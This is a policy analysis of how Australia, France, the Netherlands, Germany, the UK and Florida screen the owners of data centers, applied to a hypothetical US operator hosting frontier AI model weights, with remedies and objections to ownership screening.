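The Australian government published its Hosting Certification Framework in March 2021, while the defense department was still in Ultimo. The framework applies to data center and cloud companies that hold sensitive government data, systems shared across government, or systems classified as PROTECTED. It has governed new contracts and extensions since June 30, 2022. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Framework overview* sets out three levels:

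| Level | What the host accepts | What it may hold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strategic | The government can specify conditions on ownership and control | Sensitive data, including for agencies at high risk |
| Assured | Financial penalties if its ownership, control or operations change in a way that raises the risk | Sensitive data that the agency thinks needs no extra protection |
| Uncertified | Nothing | Non-sensitive data, or data the agency's own risk assessment allows |

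The penalties are meant to cover what the government would spend on moving its data to another host. Strategic hosts face larger penalties than Assured hosts and have to report more. If such a clause had existed in 2016, Global Switch might have had to pay part of the agencies' moving costs, and the buyers would have had to allow for that in their price.

An applicant must show that "low-risk entities" own most of the company, and explain how the people who control it will make decisions consistent with Australia's interests. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Service Providers* also lists many ties that a share register leaves out, including the owners of the land, buildings and monitoring systems, and foreign suppliers of water, gas and backup power. Low-risk companies must own and control the firms that provide guards, cleaning and technical maintenance. A certified cloud provider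 may use only data centers, or separate areas within them, that also meet the framework's requirements, so the owners of those buildings are checked too.

A low-risk owner does not have to be Australian. Amazon Web Services was among the first four cloud providers certified at the Strategic level, according to iTnews' *Govt certifies first four 'strategic' cloud providers*, and the early Strategic data center companies included the American company Equinix and Japan's Fujitsu. The public guidance does not define "low-risk" or give an ownership percentage for any country. Officials can therefore treat an American pension fund and a Chinese state bank differently, but a host considering a new investor cannot work out in advance whether officials will consider that investor low-risk.

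Certification takes three to six months on average. Afterward the host must warn the department of any planned change that could harm the government, and an AI developer would want the same early warning. The host must also file a form on its contracts twice a year and go through a review every year.

The Australian Department of Home Affairs is now rewriting the framework. Its *Hosting Certification Framework Invitation to Consultation* (2025) proposed periodic audits and graduated sanctions, which suggests that the existing checks relied a good deal on what hosts reported. Since November 3, 2025, the department has accepted no new registrations, which protects established hosts from new competitors. Hosts already certified cannot apply for additional assessments until the reforms are complete.

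In April 2026 the department consulted certified hosts about a standard version of the deed that binds them, according to Gliddon's *Government to strengthen security and governance rules for cloud, data hosting platforms* (2026). The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *PSPF Release 2026 now available* (2026) says the government's security policy for 2026 "enables future reforms" to the framework, so the work was evidently unfinished when that policy came out.

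Australia will also require large technology suppliers that want a government-wide contract to show better protection against control under foreign law, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens sovereignty requirements for major technology contracts*. This could affect even American cloud providers with the highest certification, because the US CLOUD Act applies to them wherever they store the data.

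### SecNumCloud and its limits on non-European owners

France sets exact numerical limits on foreign ownership in SecNumCloud, a security standard for cloud services from ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency. Applying is voluntary, but providers need the qualification to win certain work because the French government's cloud policy recommends qualified services for its most sensitive data. The ownership rules are in version 3.2 of the standard, ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022), which the agency was still using for new decisions in December 2025.

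The provider must have its registered office, central administration and main establishment in the European Union. Companies based outside the EU may hold no more than 24% of its capital or votes individually and no more than 39% together, directly or indirectly. They may not have a contractual veto or the right to appoint most of its board.

If the provider is publicly traded, the limits count only non-EU shareholders whose stakes must be disclosed under French law, generally those above 5%. Many smaller non-EU holdings could therefore take total non-EU ownership above 39%. The ban on vetoes also appears to apply only to shareholders, so it may not cover a non-EU bank that owns no shares but can veto new debt or asset sales under a loan agreement.

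The standard also restricts suppliers. A company from outside the EU, or controlled by one, may supply part of the service only if it has no technical means of obtaining customers' data. This clause covers whatever customers entrust to the provider, which would include model weights. The supplier must also leave the provider able to keep the service running, either with its own staff or with help from at least two other companies. Alternatively, the supplier can be qualified itself.

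For remote maintenance, a technician who has not passed the provider's background checks must connect through a secure gateway, where someone who has passed them watches each action live and can block it. The provider keeps a list of every company involved in the service, including the air conditioning supplier.

All customer data must stay in the EU, and staff must administer the service from there. An independent auditor examines the service every year. If a change in law, organization or technology could affect compliance with the ownership rules, the provider has a month to tell its customers, but a frontier AI developer would need to know sooner. Customers can leave without penalty if the service loses its qualification.

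### American technology under French control

The ownership limits exclude Google, Microsoft and Amazon as providers, but French companies can qualify while using American software. S3NS, a company of the French defense group Thales, qualified using Google Cloud technology. On December 17, 2025, ANSSI's *Décision de qualification d'un service* (2025) approved S3NS's main service for three years and found that the service protects customers against non-European law.

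Under the standard, the provider receives Google's software updates in an isolated area, on equipment it runs itself, and checks that they are authentic and harmless before installing them on the French machines. Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification* describes the service as the first Google Cloud region to run autonomously. Thales has an interest in this claim because it sells the service, but ANSSI's decision is independent evidence that the separation met ANSSI's tests.

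The separation is easier to prove for access than for code, because a French administrator can refuse a login from California but can hardly read every line of a large update. The TikTok joint venture in the United States has the same difficulty with software from ByteDance. If the US government ordered Google to stop supplying updates, S3NS would have to keep the cloud running on the software it already had, and would find it harder to fix new security flaws over time. The standard does not specify how long a provider must be able to operate without updates.

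Bleu offers Microsoft's Azure cloud and office software in a similar way. According to Orange Business, the French companies Orange and Capgemini set it up in January 2024 and each own half. ActuIA's *Orange Business obtains SecNumCloud security visa for its Cloud Avenue SecNum offering* reported that Bleu was still waiting for its SecNumCloud qualification, which was due in the first half of 2026. A customer that needs a qualified service should check whether Bleu has since received it.

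An American developer could place weights with either venture, because the standard limits the nationality of the provider's owners but not of its customers. The developer would gain little from the protection against American law, since it is already subject to that law. It would benefit more from the limits on suppliers' access and remote maintenance.

### EU-wide cloud rules

The European Union has not adopted the French limits. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published a first draft of a common cloud certificate in 2020. Later drafts reserved the highest level for companies with European headquarters and control. Several governments and the American providers objected, and a 2024 draft dropped the requirement, although France wanted to keep it. No EU-wide ownership limit for cloud companies appears to be in force, so a host that meets one member state's conditions may face different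 ones in another.

In October 2025 the European Commission published a framework for its own cloud purchases that scores bidders partly on who owns them and which foreign laws apply to them. It affects companies that sell to the Commission but creates no duty for private developers.

Investment screening has moved faster than certification. In May 2026 the European Parliament approved a revision of the EU's screening regulation that identifies digital infrastructure as strategically relevant and widens the range of deals every member state must review, according to Freshfields.

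### Dutch, German and British reviews of share purchases

Since October 2020, the Netherlands has required buyers to notify the government when they acquire at least 30% of the votes in a data center with a capacity of 50 megawatts or more, or in a company that provides data center services to critical government authorities. Freshfields notes that this applies to Dutch and other EU buyers too. The government therefore sees a deal even if it doesn't yet know that a foreign investor is behind the European buyer. No prohibition or condition on a data center deal has become public so far.

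Germany's threshold is much lower, at 3.5 megawatts. Buyers from outside the EU and its free-trade partners have generally had to file when acquiring at least 10% of the votes in a critical infrastructure company. According to Freshfields, two newer laws also impose physical security and cybersecurity duties on operators, whoever owns them, and often give them 24 hours to report a cyber incident. These duties continue after a sale, whereas the investment review normally ends with a decision.

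A site's electrical capacity is a rough guide to the security risk it poses. One Nvidia GB200 rack uses about 120 kilowatts and has enough memory for a two-terabyte model. Before allowing for cooling, a site at Germany's 3.5-megawatt threshold could power nearly 30 of these racks, and one at the Netherlands' 50-megawatt threshold could power more than 400. The German threshold therefore excludes few sites that could serve a frontier model to many customers, while the Dutch one excludes quite a few. Even the German threshold would exclude a small building with a single rack, where a thief could still steal a complete copy of a model.

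In the United Kingdom, buyers must currently notify the government of a data center deal only if the company serves certain public authorities, directly or through others. The duty generally starts when a buyer's stake passes 25%, and a deal completed without the necessary approval is legally void. The government can also call in other acquisitions that concern it for review, provided it learns about them.

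Ministers plan to extend the duty in late 2026 or early 2027 to all data centers run by third parties, meaning companies that run machines or buildings for others. The duty would then cover companies that host model weights for developers, but not a developer's own data center.

### Florida's SB 484

Florida's SB 484 bars public electric utilities from knowingly serving large facilities that "foreign countries of concern" own or control, according to a Florida Senate bill summary. Most of the law deals with electricity prices, water and local planning. It passed the state Senate 31 to 6 and the House 92 to 16, and took effect on July 1, 2026, according to FSU College of Law's *Florida's New Data Center Framework*.

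A large customer is one that expects to draw at least 50 megawatts at a single location in its peak month (The Capitolist, *DeSantis signs legislation imposing regulations on data centers, large power users*). The countries are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria and Venezuela (The Floridian, *DeSantis Signs Legislation Regulating AI Data Centers, Protections for Ratepayers*, 2026).

The bill defines "controlled by", according to a Florida Senate committee analysis. The definition may well follow an older Florida law on government contracts, which presumes that anyone with 25% of a company's votes or profits has a controlling interest. If it does, an investor with 25% would have to show that it did not control the host.

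Refusing power is a severe remedy because an AI data center cannot run without it, but the restriction is easy to get around. The word "knowingly" favors an owner who hides behind nominees, and a utility has little experience tracing beneficial owners. A host could also generate its own electricity with gas turbines. Florida's utility law usually does not count city-owned utilities and cooperatives as "public utilities", so a host might be able to buy power from one of them. If a listed country took over an operating host, a utility that learned of the takeover might have to cut off innocent tenants as well.

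#### Court challenges to similar laws

Opponents of state laws on foreign ownership usually argue that they discriminate by national origin, or that they intrude on foreign affairs and on the work of CFIUS. Courts have not settled either point.

The case closest to data centers comes from Arkansas, which restricted foreign ownership of land and cryptocurrency mines. Jones Eagle, a cryptocurrency mining company owned by a US citizen born in China, sued. In December 2024 a federal judge temporarily blocked the state from enforcing the laws against the company because she thought federal power over foreign affairs probably overrode them. The state appealed.

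In November 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block a 2023 Florida law that limits land purchases by people domiciled in China. The judges found that the plaintiffs could not challenge the main ban because they had settled in Florida, so the court did not decide whether the ban is constitutional.

Neither dispute concerned electricity, which states have long regulated, so Florida has a better argument for SB 484 than it would have for a general ban on foreign investors. But the provision depends on which government owns the customer, which weakens the argument because ownership has little to do with the price or reliability of power.

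### The same stake under six sets of rules

The rules differ most in what starts the check:

| Place | What starts the check | Ownership threshold | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australia | Bid to hold sensitive government data, then yearly reviews | Low-risk owners must have a majority | Refusal, conditions or penalties |
| France | Provider's application, then audits and reported changes | 24% for one non-EU company, 39% for all | Refusal or loss of the qualification |
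| Netherlands | Purchase of votes, generally in a site of at least 50 megawatts | 30% | Prohibition or conditions |
| Germany | Purchase of votes in a site of at least 3.5 megawatts | Generally 10% for a non-EU buyer | Prohibition or conditions |
| United Kingdom | Purchase of votes in a host for certain public bodies, and in any third-party host under the plan | Generally above 25% | Prohibition or conditions |
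| Florida | Electricity service of at least 50 megawatts | Ownership or control by a listed country | No service from a public utility |

Suppose a Chinese state-owned company buys 26% of the votes in the operator of a 20-megawatt data center that serves private customers. It would have to notify the government in Germany, but in the United Kingdom only once the planned reform took effect. The Dutch duty to notify would not apply because the site and the stake are both too small, and Florida's would not apply because the site draws too little power.

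In France, an operator with a SecNumCloud qualification would lose it after the deal because the buyer would exceed the 24% limit. A certified Australian operator would have to report the deal in advance. It might still have a majority of low-risk owners, but the department could decide that the new shareholder had too much influence.

The French and Australian certification rules are the most thorough of the six, but an operator with no government customers could ignore them. Investment screening covers private hosts too, but like CFIUS, it may not cover newly built data centers, and it may miss owners who bought before the rules existed.

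Global Switch could now have such an owner. After selling its Australian sites, it kept data centers in London, Paris, Frankfurt, Amsterdam and other cities. It has announced that its Paris site will house one of Europe's largest installations of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If the company still belongs to the Chinese investors who held nearly all of it in 2019, a Chinese-owned landlord will have physical access to a building full of advanced American chips. The American headquarters test for chip exports does not cover landlords, and SecNumCloud applies only if the cloud provider seeks the qualification. A provider that does seek it could still rent from Global Switch if the landlord had no technical means of reaching the data.

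## How well these tools fit a compute operator

Suppose an American company called Millrace runs a data center in Ohio with three halls of 20 megawatts each. Millrace owns the building and the chips, and its staff run the machines. A private American developer runs a frontier model in Hall C. Manufacturers and film studios rent the other two halls and encrypt their data.

Millrace's largest shareholder is an investment fund owned by the government of an EU country that is a close US ally. In 2024, two years before the developer moved in, the fund bought 45% of the votes without telling CFIUS. American investors hold the rest, none with more than 5%. The fund has one of the seven board seats and sends an observer, who cannot vote but receives the same papers as the directors. A Chinese manufacturer supplied the cooling equipment for all three halls, and the manufacturer's technicians maintain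 it through a permanent remote login. Millrace has no government contracts.

### Millrace under four sets of rules

CFIUS could probably review the fund's purchase as an acquisition of control. To outvote the fund, holders of more than about 82% of the other shares would have to vote together, which seldom happens when ownership is so scattered. But Millrace is probably not a TID US business, because it only buys and runs its chips, owns no listed infrastructure and cannot read its customers' data. The fund therefore probably had no duty to file, and CFIUS may not know about the deal.

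If CFIUS did open a case, it would probably see little threat from an allied government. It might clear the deal, perhaps on condition that the fund's director and observer receive no details of Hall C's security. The Chinese login is harder to address because CFIUS can impose conditions only for risks that result from the investment, and the login would exist with or without the fund.

The FOCI rules would apply only if Millrace sought classified work. The choice of agreement would then depend on whether the fund effectively controlled the company. DCSA gives a 25% shareholder with a board seat as its example for a security control agreement. With 45% and no other large shareholder, the fund would more likely need a special security agreement or a proxy agreement. Either would protect the government's information, but the developer would still have to protect its own weights.

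The November 2026 export rule does not require a license for Millrace's arrangement, because Millrace buys its chips inside the United States and its tenant is American.

A French-style cap would be the strictest of the four. If the United States copied the French limits and made them compulsory for anyone who hosts frontier weights, no foreign investor could hold more than 24% of Millrace. The fund would have to sell almost half its stake, however friendly its government. Under the actual French standard, the American shareholders would be the problem instead, because it counts them as foreign and the fund as European. The American shareholders together hold 55%, well above the 39% limit on combined foreign holdings.

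| Rule | Does it apply to Millrace? | Result for the fund | Result for the Chinese login |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CFIUS | Yes, if the committee learns of the purchase | Probably clearance, perhaps with conditions | Probably no change |
| FOCI | Only if Millrace seeks classified work | Probably a special security agreement or a proxy agreement | Millrace has to report the contract |
| November 2026 export rule | No | None | None |
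| Compulsory French-style cap | Yes | Has to sell 21 percentage points | Supplier may have no technical route to tenants' data, and Millrace's staff supervise each session |

If the fund sold down to 24% and kept its director and observer, it would satisfy the cap. CFIUS might also lose jurisdiction, since a 24% holder with one of seven board seats may not have control. But the fund would still receive every security audit that went to the board.

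If the fund kept all its shares but gave up its votes, its director and its observer, much as G42 accepted non-voting shares in Cerebras, it could no longer choose managers or read the audits. The cap would still exclude it, because the French limits cover capital as well as votes. A numerical cap is easy to apply, but here it would reject a safer arrangement than the one it accepted in the first version of the case.

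### The assumptions behind FOCI

FOCI is the most detailed of these systems, and RAND has suggested that developers use its guidelines to vet their own investors. FOCI was built for companies like the radar maker in the earlier example, and it rests on five assumptions about them. The assumptions that the sensitive work can be separated from the rest and that everyone knows which information is protected partly hold for Millrace, but the other three mostly fail.

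#### A customer that can withhold contracts

The Defense Department can enforce a FOCI agreement because the company wants its contracts.

As Millrace's customer, the developer has the most bargaining power before it signs the lease. Once the model is serving customers from Hall C, the developer would lose computing capacity by leaving and may be unable to replace it. Millrace would lose the rent only until another tenant took the hall, which might not take long when chips are scarce. The developer also cannot stop others from renting from Millrace.

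Several large developers could strengthen their position by insisting on the same terms, because a host that didn't meet them would lose much of its market. The developers would need legal advice first, because competitors who agree to avoid a supplier can break competition law.

#### Information with a legal classification

Model weights are normally a trade secret. Stealing one for a foreign government is a federal crime, but the law lets the owner decide who gets access, whereas it forbids a company to show classified documents to anyone without a clearance. The owner must also take reasonable steps to keep the weights secret, so a careless choice of host could weaken a later claim in court.

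A contract can supply much of what is missing. The developer can list the weights, checkpoints, encryption keys and plans of the hall's network as protected material, and forbid Millrace from showing them to any shareholder. A file of weights is easier to identify than many defense secrets, such as an engineer's knowledge of how a radar works. The contract binds the fund only if the fund signs it too.

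#### Cleared staff

FOCI agreements depend on directors, managers and engineers whom the government has investigated. Millrace has no classified contract, so nobody can sponsor its staff for clearances. It can check their criminal records, employment history and perhaps debts, but it cannot see what intelligence agencies know about them. An applicant recruited by a foreign intelligence service may pass every check an employer is allowed to make.

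The developer could put its own staff in the hall and require two people for any work on an open machine. This would reduce its dependence on Millrace's hiring, though the developer, like Millrace, has no access to government files. The Global Crossing agreement, which let US security agencies reject staff for sensitive positions, is a better model for a private company. The government had a reason to screen those staff because the network carried its communications, and it would need a comparable interest in Hall C.

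#### Work that the company can separate

The radar maker can lock its classified laboratory and let the owner's staff visit the sales office. Millrace can lock Hall C in the same way, but the hall shares its power supply, cooling controls, guards and network with the rest of the site, and the same administrators may manage the machines in all three halls. Someone who gets into the cooling system through the Chinese login could overheat Hall C without going near it.

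How far the work can be separated depends on what the developer rents. If the developer rents the whole hall and brings its own software, Millrace's administrators don't need accounts on the machines. If it buys ordinary cloud service, the same software may assign work to Hall C and run the film studios' machines next door.

#### An owner content to be passive

A proxy board works best when the owner wants only dividends. A state fund may have wider aims, such as securing computing capacity for its own country's companies or learning how the AI industry works. Even a fund that starts out passive will find it hard to stay that way at Millrace, because the company keeps needing its money.

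Suppose Millrace is worth $2.4 billion and has to spend $2 billion on new chips for its three halls. Banks lend $1.4 billion, and Millrace sells $600 million of new shares. The fund's choices lead to very different companies:

| What the fund does | Money it adds | Stake afterward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buys none of the new shares | $0 | 36% |
| Buys enough to keep its percentage | $270 million | 45% |
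| Buys all of them | $600 million | 56% |

If no one else invests, the fund can become the majority owner without making special demands. It can also offer the money in return for a second director or a say in the choice of security contractor. Millrace would face a similar negotiation every few years as its chips aged. The radar maker can pay for most of its work out of its contracts, so it rarely has to bargain with its owner this way.

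If Millrace won a classified contract for Hall A, the first and third assumptions would hold again, since the government could threaten to take its business elsewhere and grant staff security clearances. The private tenant in Hall C might benefit from better guards and a more careful board. But DCSA would inspect what the government had put there, and a breach that affected only the private tenant's weights might not count as a violation.

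### Six remedies for Millrace

The developer and the government could respond to the fund's stake in several ways.

| Remedy | What it stops | What it does not stop | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Special security agreement | Fund's director seeing protected material or overseeing its security | Theft by technicians, misuse of the Chinese login | Outside directors, security staff and written plans |
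| Proxy board | Fund choosing directors and, through them, managers | The same | Fund may refuse to invest again |
| Separately governed hall | Access through shared staff, networks and managers | Loss of shared power, attacks by the hall's own staff | Duplicate guards, cooling and network |
| Developer-held encryption keys | Copying readable weights from storage | Physical attacks on running machines, shutdown | A key service that has to work at all times |
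| Government veto | A sale, a closure or the removal of the security chief | Secret copying | Political interference and a lower share price |
| Refusal | Everything the fund could do through Millrace | Hacking and insiders at the next host | The loss of 20 megawatts |

#### The two FOCI agreements

DCSA signs special security agreements only for classified work, so the developer would have to write similar terms into its lease. Millrace could set up a security committee of independent directors, exclude the fund's director and observer, and send the committee every audit of Hall C. The developer could ask for the right to reject candidates for the committee.

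The private version would be harder to enforce. Under the real agreement, the outside directors answer to the government as well as the company, and DCSA can invalidate the clearance after a breach. Under the lease, the directors would owe their legal duties to Millrace and its shareholders, including the fund. A developer that discovered a breach could sue, claim an agreed penalty or leave.

A proxy board fits Millrace poorly. The proxy holders would vote the fund's 45%, and because the other shares are widely scattered, they could in practice choose the whole board. American investors, who own most of the company, might object to handing it to people with no money at stake. A company with a proxy board also has to be financially self-sufficient, but Millrace may need the fund to provide the next $600 million. The fund would have little reason to invest if it could neither vote nor send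 engineers on routine visits. Proxy agreements expire after five years, so Millrace might have to renew its agreement just as it needed more chips.

#### A separate hall

Millrace could instead move Hall C into a subsidiary with its own directors, guards, administrators and network. The fund would keep its share of the profits but have no part in choosing the subsidiary's board. Millrace could remove the Chinese login from the hall by replacing the cooling equipment with another supplier's. The subsidiary could also borrow separately, so that lenders could not take Hall C if another part of the company defaulted.

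Separating Hall C would use space and money that Millrace now saves by sharing resources among its halls. One spare cooling unit might protect all three halls today, but a separate Hall C would need its own. Hall C's guards could not cover shifts in the other halls, and the developer could not easily use idle chips there on a busy day.

Global Switch separated its Australian business from its Chinese owners in a broadly similar way, and Australia's defense department still left. A customer with very sensitive data may therefore want more than separation. The department could afford this caution because public money paid for the move and for years of extra guards.

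#### Encryption keys

The developer can keep the encryption keys on its own machines and release them to Hall C only after checking the software there. This requires no permission from the fund or the government and costs much less than a second cooling plant. If a new owner took over Millrace, the developer could shut down the model and withhold the keys, leaving only encrypted files on Millrace's drives.

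Withholding the decryption keys does not protect weights already loaded onto the chips, so the developer would have to shut the model down first. Someone who can open a running server may also get around the encryption, so keys work best when the servers are in a separate hall that fewer people can enter. If the key service fails, the model cannot restart, so the developer needs an equally secure backup service.

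IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that American companies offer confidential computing abroad to customers who want privacy guarantees from an American supplier. An American developer that rents from Millrace is in almost the opposite situation, but like a foreign bank that rents from an American cloud, it needs protection from the company that runs the machines. Demand from one group could therefore help pay for better products for the other.

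#### A veto or a refusal

An allied fund might accept a high offer from a buyer with closer ties to China. A golden share like the one in US Steel would let the government veto that sale, though CFIUS could review it anyway if it gave another foreign buyer control. The veto would add more in cases CFIUS cannot reach, such as the closure of Hall C or the dismissal of its security chief. The government has no obvious way to obtain a golden share from Millrace without a new law or a CFIUS agreement about the 2024 purchase.

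A right to leave when ownership changes can give the developer part of the same protection. It does not stop the sale, but a buyer will pay less for a data center whose main tenant may leave.

Refusal is the only remedy that removes the fund's influence entirely. If Hall C contained Nvidia's GB200 racks, refusing it would mean giving up as many as about 12,000 chips, ignoring the power needed for cooling. The replacement might also be worse, because if the only free capacity belonged to a large cloud company with its own frontier model, the developer would depend on a direct competitor instead of an allied government.

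For this fund, a separate hall with developer-held keys probably gives the best protection for its cost. The two board agreements would take away the fund's access to audits but leave the machines exposed to the same technicians. The developer should insist on removing the Chinese login from Hall C in any case, since neither board agreement would do that. If the 45% owner were a Chinese state fund, refusal would be easier to justify, because the threat would be much greater and the developer could not rely on the host's staff to withstand pressure over many years.

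### Proposals on who should screen hosts

RAND's advice leaves the first check to the developer. Other proposals give the job to government, but they mostly sort data centers by country or operator and deal less with the shareholders behind a private American host.

IFP's recommendations concern the AI Exports Program, which President Trump created in July 2025 to promote American AI technology abroad. In countries that are not close allies, IFP prefers cloud services run by American companies to direct sales of chips. An American operator can check its customers, keep records of how they use the machines and cut off their access. IFP also wants the Commerce Department to set baseline security measures, such as cybersecurity requirements and checks against smuggling, for any export that gives a foreign country direct access to a large amount of advanced computing power.

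IFP would require American companies to make up most of the representatives of any bidding group that includes foreign companies. The requirement is meant to keep American taxpayers from subsidizing foreign businesses, not to screen for security risks. Millrace would probably count as an American operator under these proposals if it opened a hall in Brazil, even with foreign holders controlling 45% of its votes.

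*Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, recommends keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies and offering less advanced computing power to other partners. It names Australia and the United Kingdom as trusted partners for frontier AI and supports data centers in the Gulf with safeguards. It also recommends working through standards bodies to improve data center security. Millrace would pass a test based on country because its site is in Ohio. A security standard could add questions about Millrace's owners, but someone would have to write those questions.

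Investment law could also include the check. Massey (2025), in *AI Foundation Models and National Security*, points out that investment controls depend on a transaction, and that people can use open-source software without one. Similarly, a hosting contract escapes CFIUS review because neither side buys a stake in the other. Massey is mainly concerned with open-source models, which anyone can download, so investment rules improved to address them would not necessarily cover a closed model hosted in another company's data center.

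When a review happens matters as much as who conducts it. At Millrace, the fund bought its stake in 2024, the weights arrived in 2026, and the next sale of shares may follow within a few years. CFIUS could examine the 2024 purchase but has no reason to look again when the weights arrive. A careful developer would check the owners in 2026 but would learn of the next sale only if the lease required Millrace to report it. Australia's certification system would cover all three events for a company that hosts government data, but private developers have no equivalent.

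### What the pending bills and the Accord cover

Three bills in Congress would regulate frontier AI, but published summaries of them include no rule on who may host model weights or how hosts must protect the weights. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three bills, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

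Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November 2026 and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on December 2. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports, more transparency, civil penalties and emergency power to stop a dangerous model. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the bill would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could notice a careless hosting arrangement, but their task is to test models.

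Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Before approving a release, a regulator could ask where the weights will be stored. By then, however, the weights may have been on a host's machines for months while the developer trained and tested the model.

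The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bill led by two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin. The original version called for risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that varied by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised it. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

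All three bills deal mainly with the developer and its model, and none of the summaries mentions a requirement to check the shareholders of a company like Millrace. Summaries like these could easily leave out a short security clause, though, and a general duty to manage risk might cover stolen weights without naming hosts. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, 2026, is similar in this respect. As described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it has four layers:

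- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- an internal team that checks the controls;
- an outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the work.

None of these layers sets a rule for hosting or for securing weights. The cybersecurity section covers models that might help with attacks or break into other systems. Some signatories, including Google and xAI, are hosts as well as developers, but they signed as companies that train and deploy models.

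The Accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. The White House has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire outside auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. An auditor checking whether a developer's controls work could reasonably ask who owns the developer's hosts and who can log in to their equipment, but Mascellino's account describes no requirement to ask.

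### Objections to screening owners

#### Lost investment

Screening could deter investment that the industry needs. The allied fund might invest in another country if Millrace asked it to give up its observer and accept limits on its director. Millrace would then have to find $600 million elsewhere or keep its old chips.

For the largest companies this loss would be small. IFP cites an estimate that the biggest American cloud companies will invest $650 billion in AI in 2026. Smaller operators depend much more on outside capital, so strict screening could leave developers with fewer hosts, most of them owned by a few large cloud companies. This is a good reason to restrict specific investor powers rather than the investment itself. The fund could keep all its shares in Millrace if it had no access to security documents and no part in running Hall C.

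#### Cover for protectionism

American operators would gain if a security rule kept out their foreign-funded competitors, and one of them might buy Millrace cheaply if the fund had to sell. The risk of protectionism is realistic. The US government used its golden share in US Steel to protect jobs, and non-European cloud companies see Europe's ownership limits as a way to favor local firms.

A published test based on what each party can do at the site would make abuse harder. The reviewer would have to identify the login, veto or appointment that caused concern, and Millrace could offer to remove it. Secret evidence would still be a problem because, even after the Ralls ruling, officials can base much of their decision on files the owner never sees.

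#### Retaliation by allies

Allied governments could respond by limiting American owners, and the United States has more to lose than most countries. IFP reports that by 2025 American companies accounted for more than half of the investment value in AI data centers built outside the United States and directly operated more than a quarter of those facilities. Egan warns that relying too much on restrictions could alienate allies, some of which already want computing power from non-American suppliers.

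France adopted its cap even though no American hosting rule had prompted it, and Australia is also tightening its requirements. The United States therefore cannot prevent such rules just by not imposing rules on its own hosts. It could reduce the friction by accepting another country's checks on that country's owners if the other country accepted American checks in return. A fixed cap on foreign ownership would do the most damage, because it would exclude friendly investors even after they had given up every power that worried the reviewer.

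#### Too few reviewers

DCSA and CFIUS already struggle to inspect the companies they oversee, and adding every data center in the country would overwhelm either of them. Tailored agreements with foreign governments also take a long time. IFP notes that American officials spent a year of intensive high-level work on the agreements with the United Arab Emirates.

A narrow rule would need far fewer people. Franklin describes the developers covered by the FRONTIER Act as a "handful of companies". A check limited to sites that hold usable copies of those companies' most capable models might cover dozens of hosts, though no public list exists. The developers could pay auditors to trace owners and test the separation between halls. Government staff would then mainly do what private auditors cannot, such as checking the names of owners and technicians against intelligence files. Such staff are scarce,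 and the same agencies also want them for CFIUS and FOCI cases.

#### Domestic owners

If the 45% owner were instead an American cloud company that trains a rival to the developer's model, CFIUS would have no foreign investor to review. The FOCI rules would not apply, the export rule would still be irrelevant, and an American version of the French cap would allow the stake. Yet this owner could use the weights at once, because it already has the chips and engineers.

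A compute operator can also be a developer's competitor, as SpaceX is when it hosts Anthropic's models while training Grok. A rival would take a large legal risk by stealing weights, because American courts can order searches, award damages and send executives to prison. It has safer ways to benefit, such as studying the developer's orders and putting its own computing needs first, both of which Anthropic warns its investors about. Foreign owners can do these things too, but a competitor has a stronger commercial reason to do them.

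Supporters of ownership screening can reply that national security law was never meant to settle disputes between competitors, and that competition law, contracts and encryption keys are better suited to that. That is fair for government review, but it does not help the developer choose a host. A developer that examines Millrace's foreign fund should ask an American owner the same questions: who appoints the guards, who reads the audits and who can log in to the machines. If the owner is a rival, the developer also needs guaranteed capacity and a rule that keeps information about its orders from the people who plan the rival's models.
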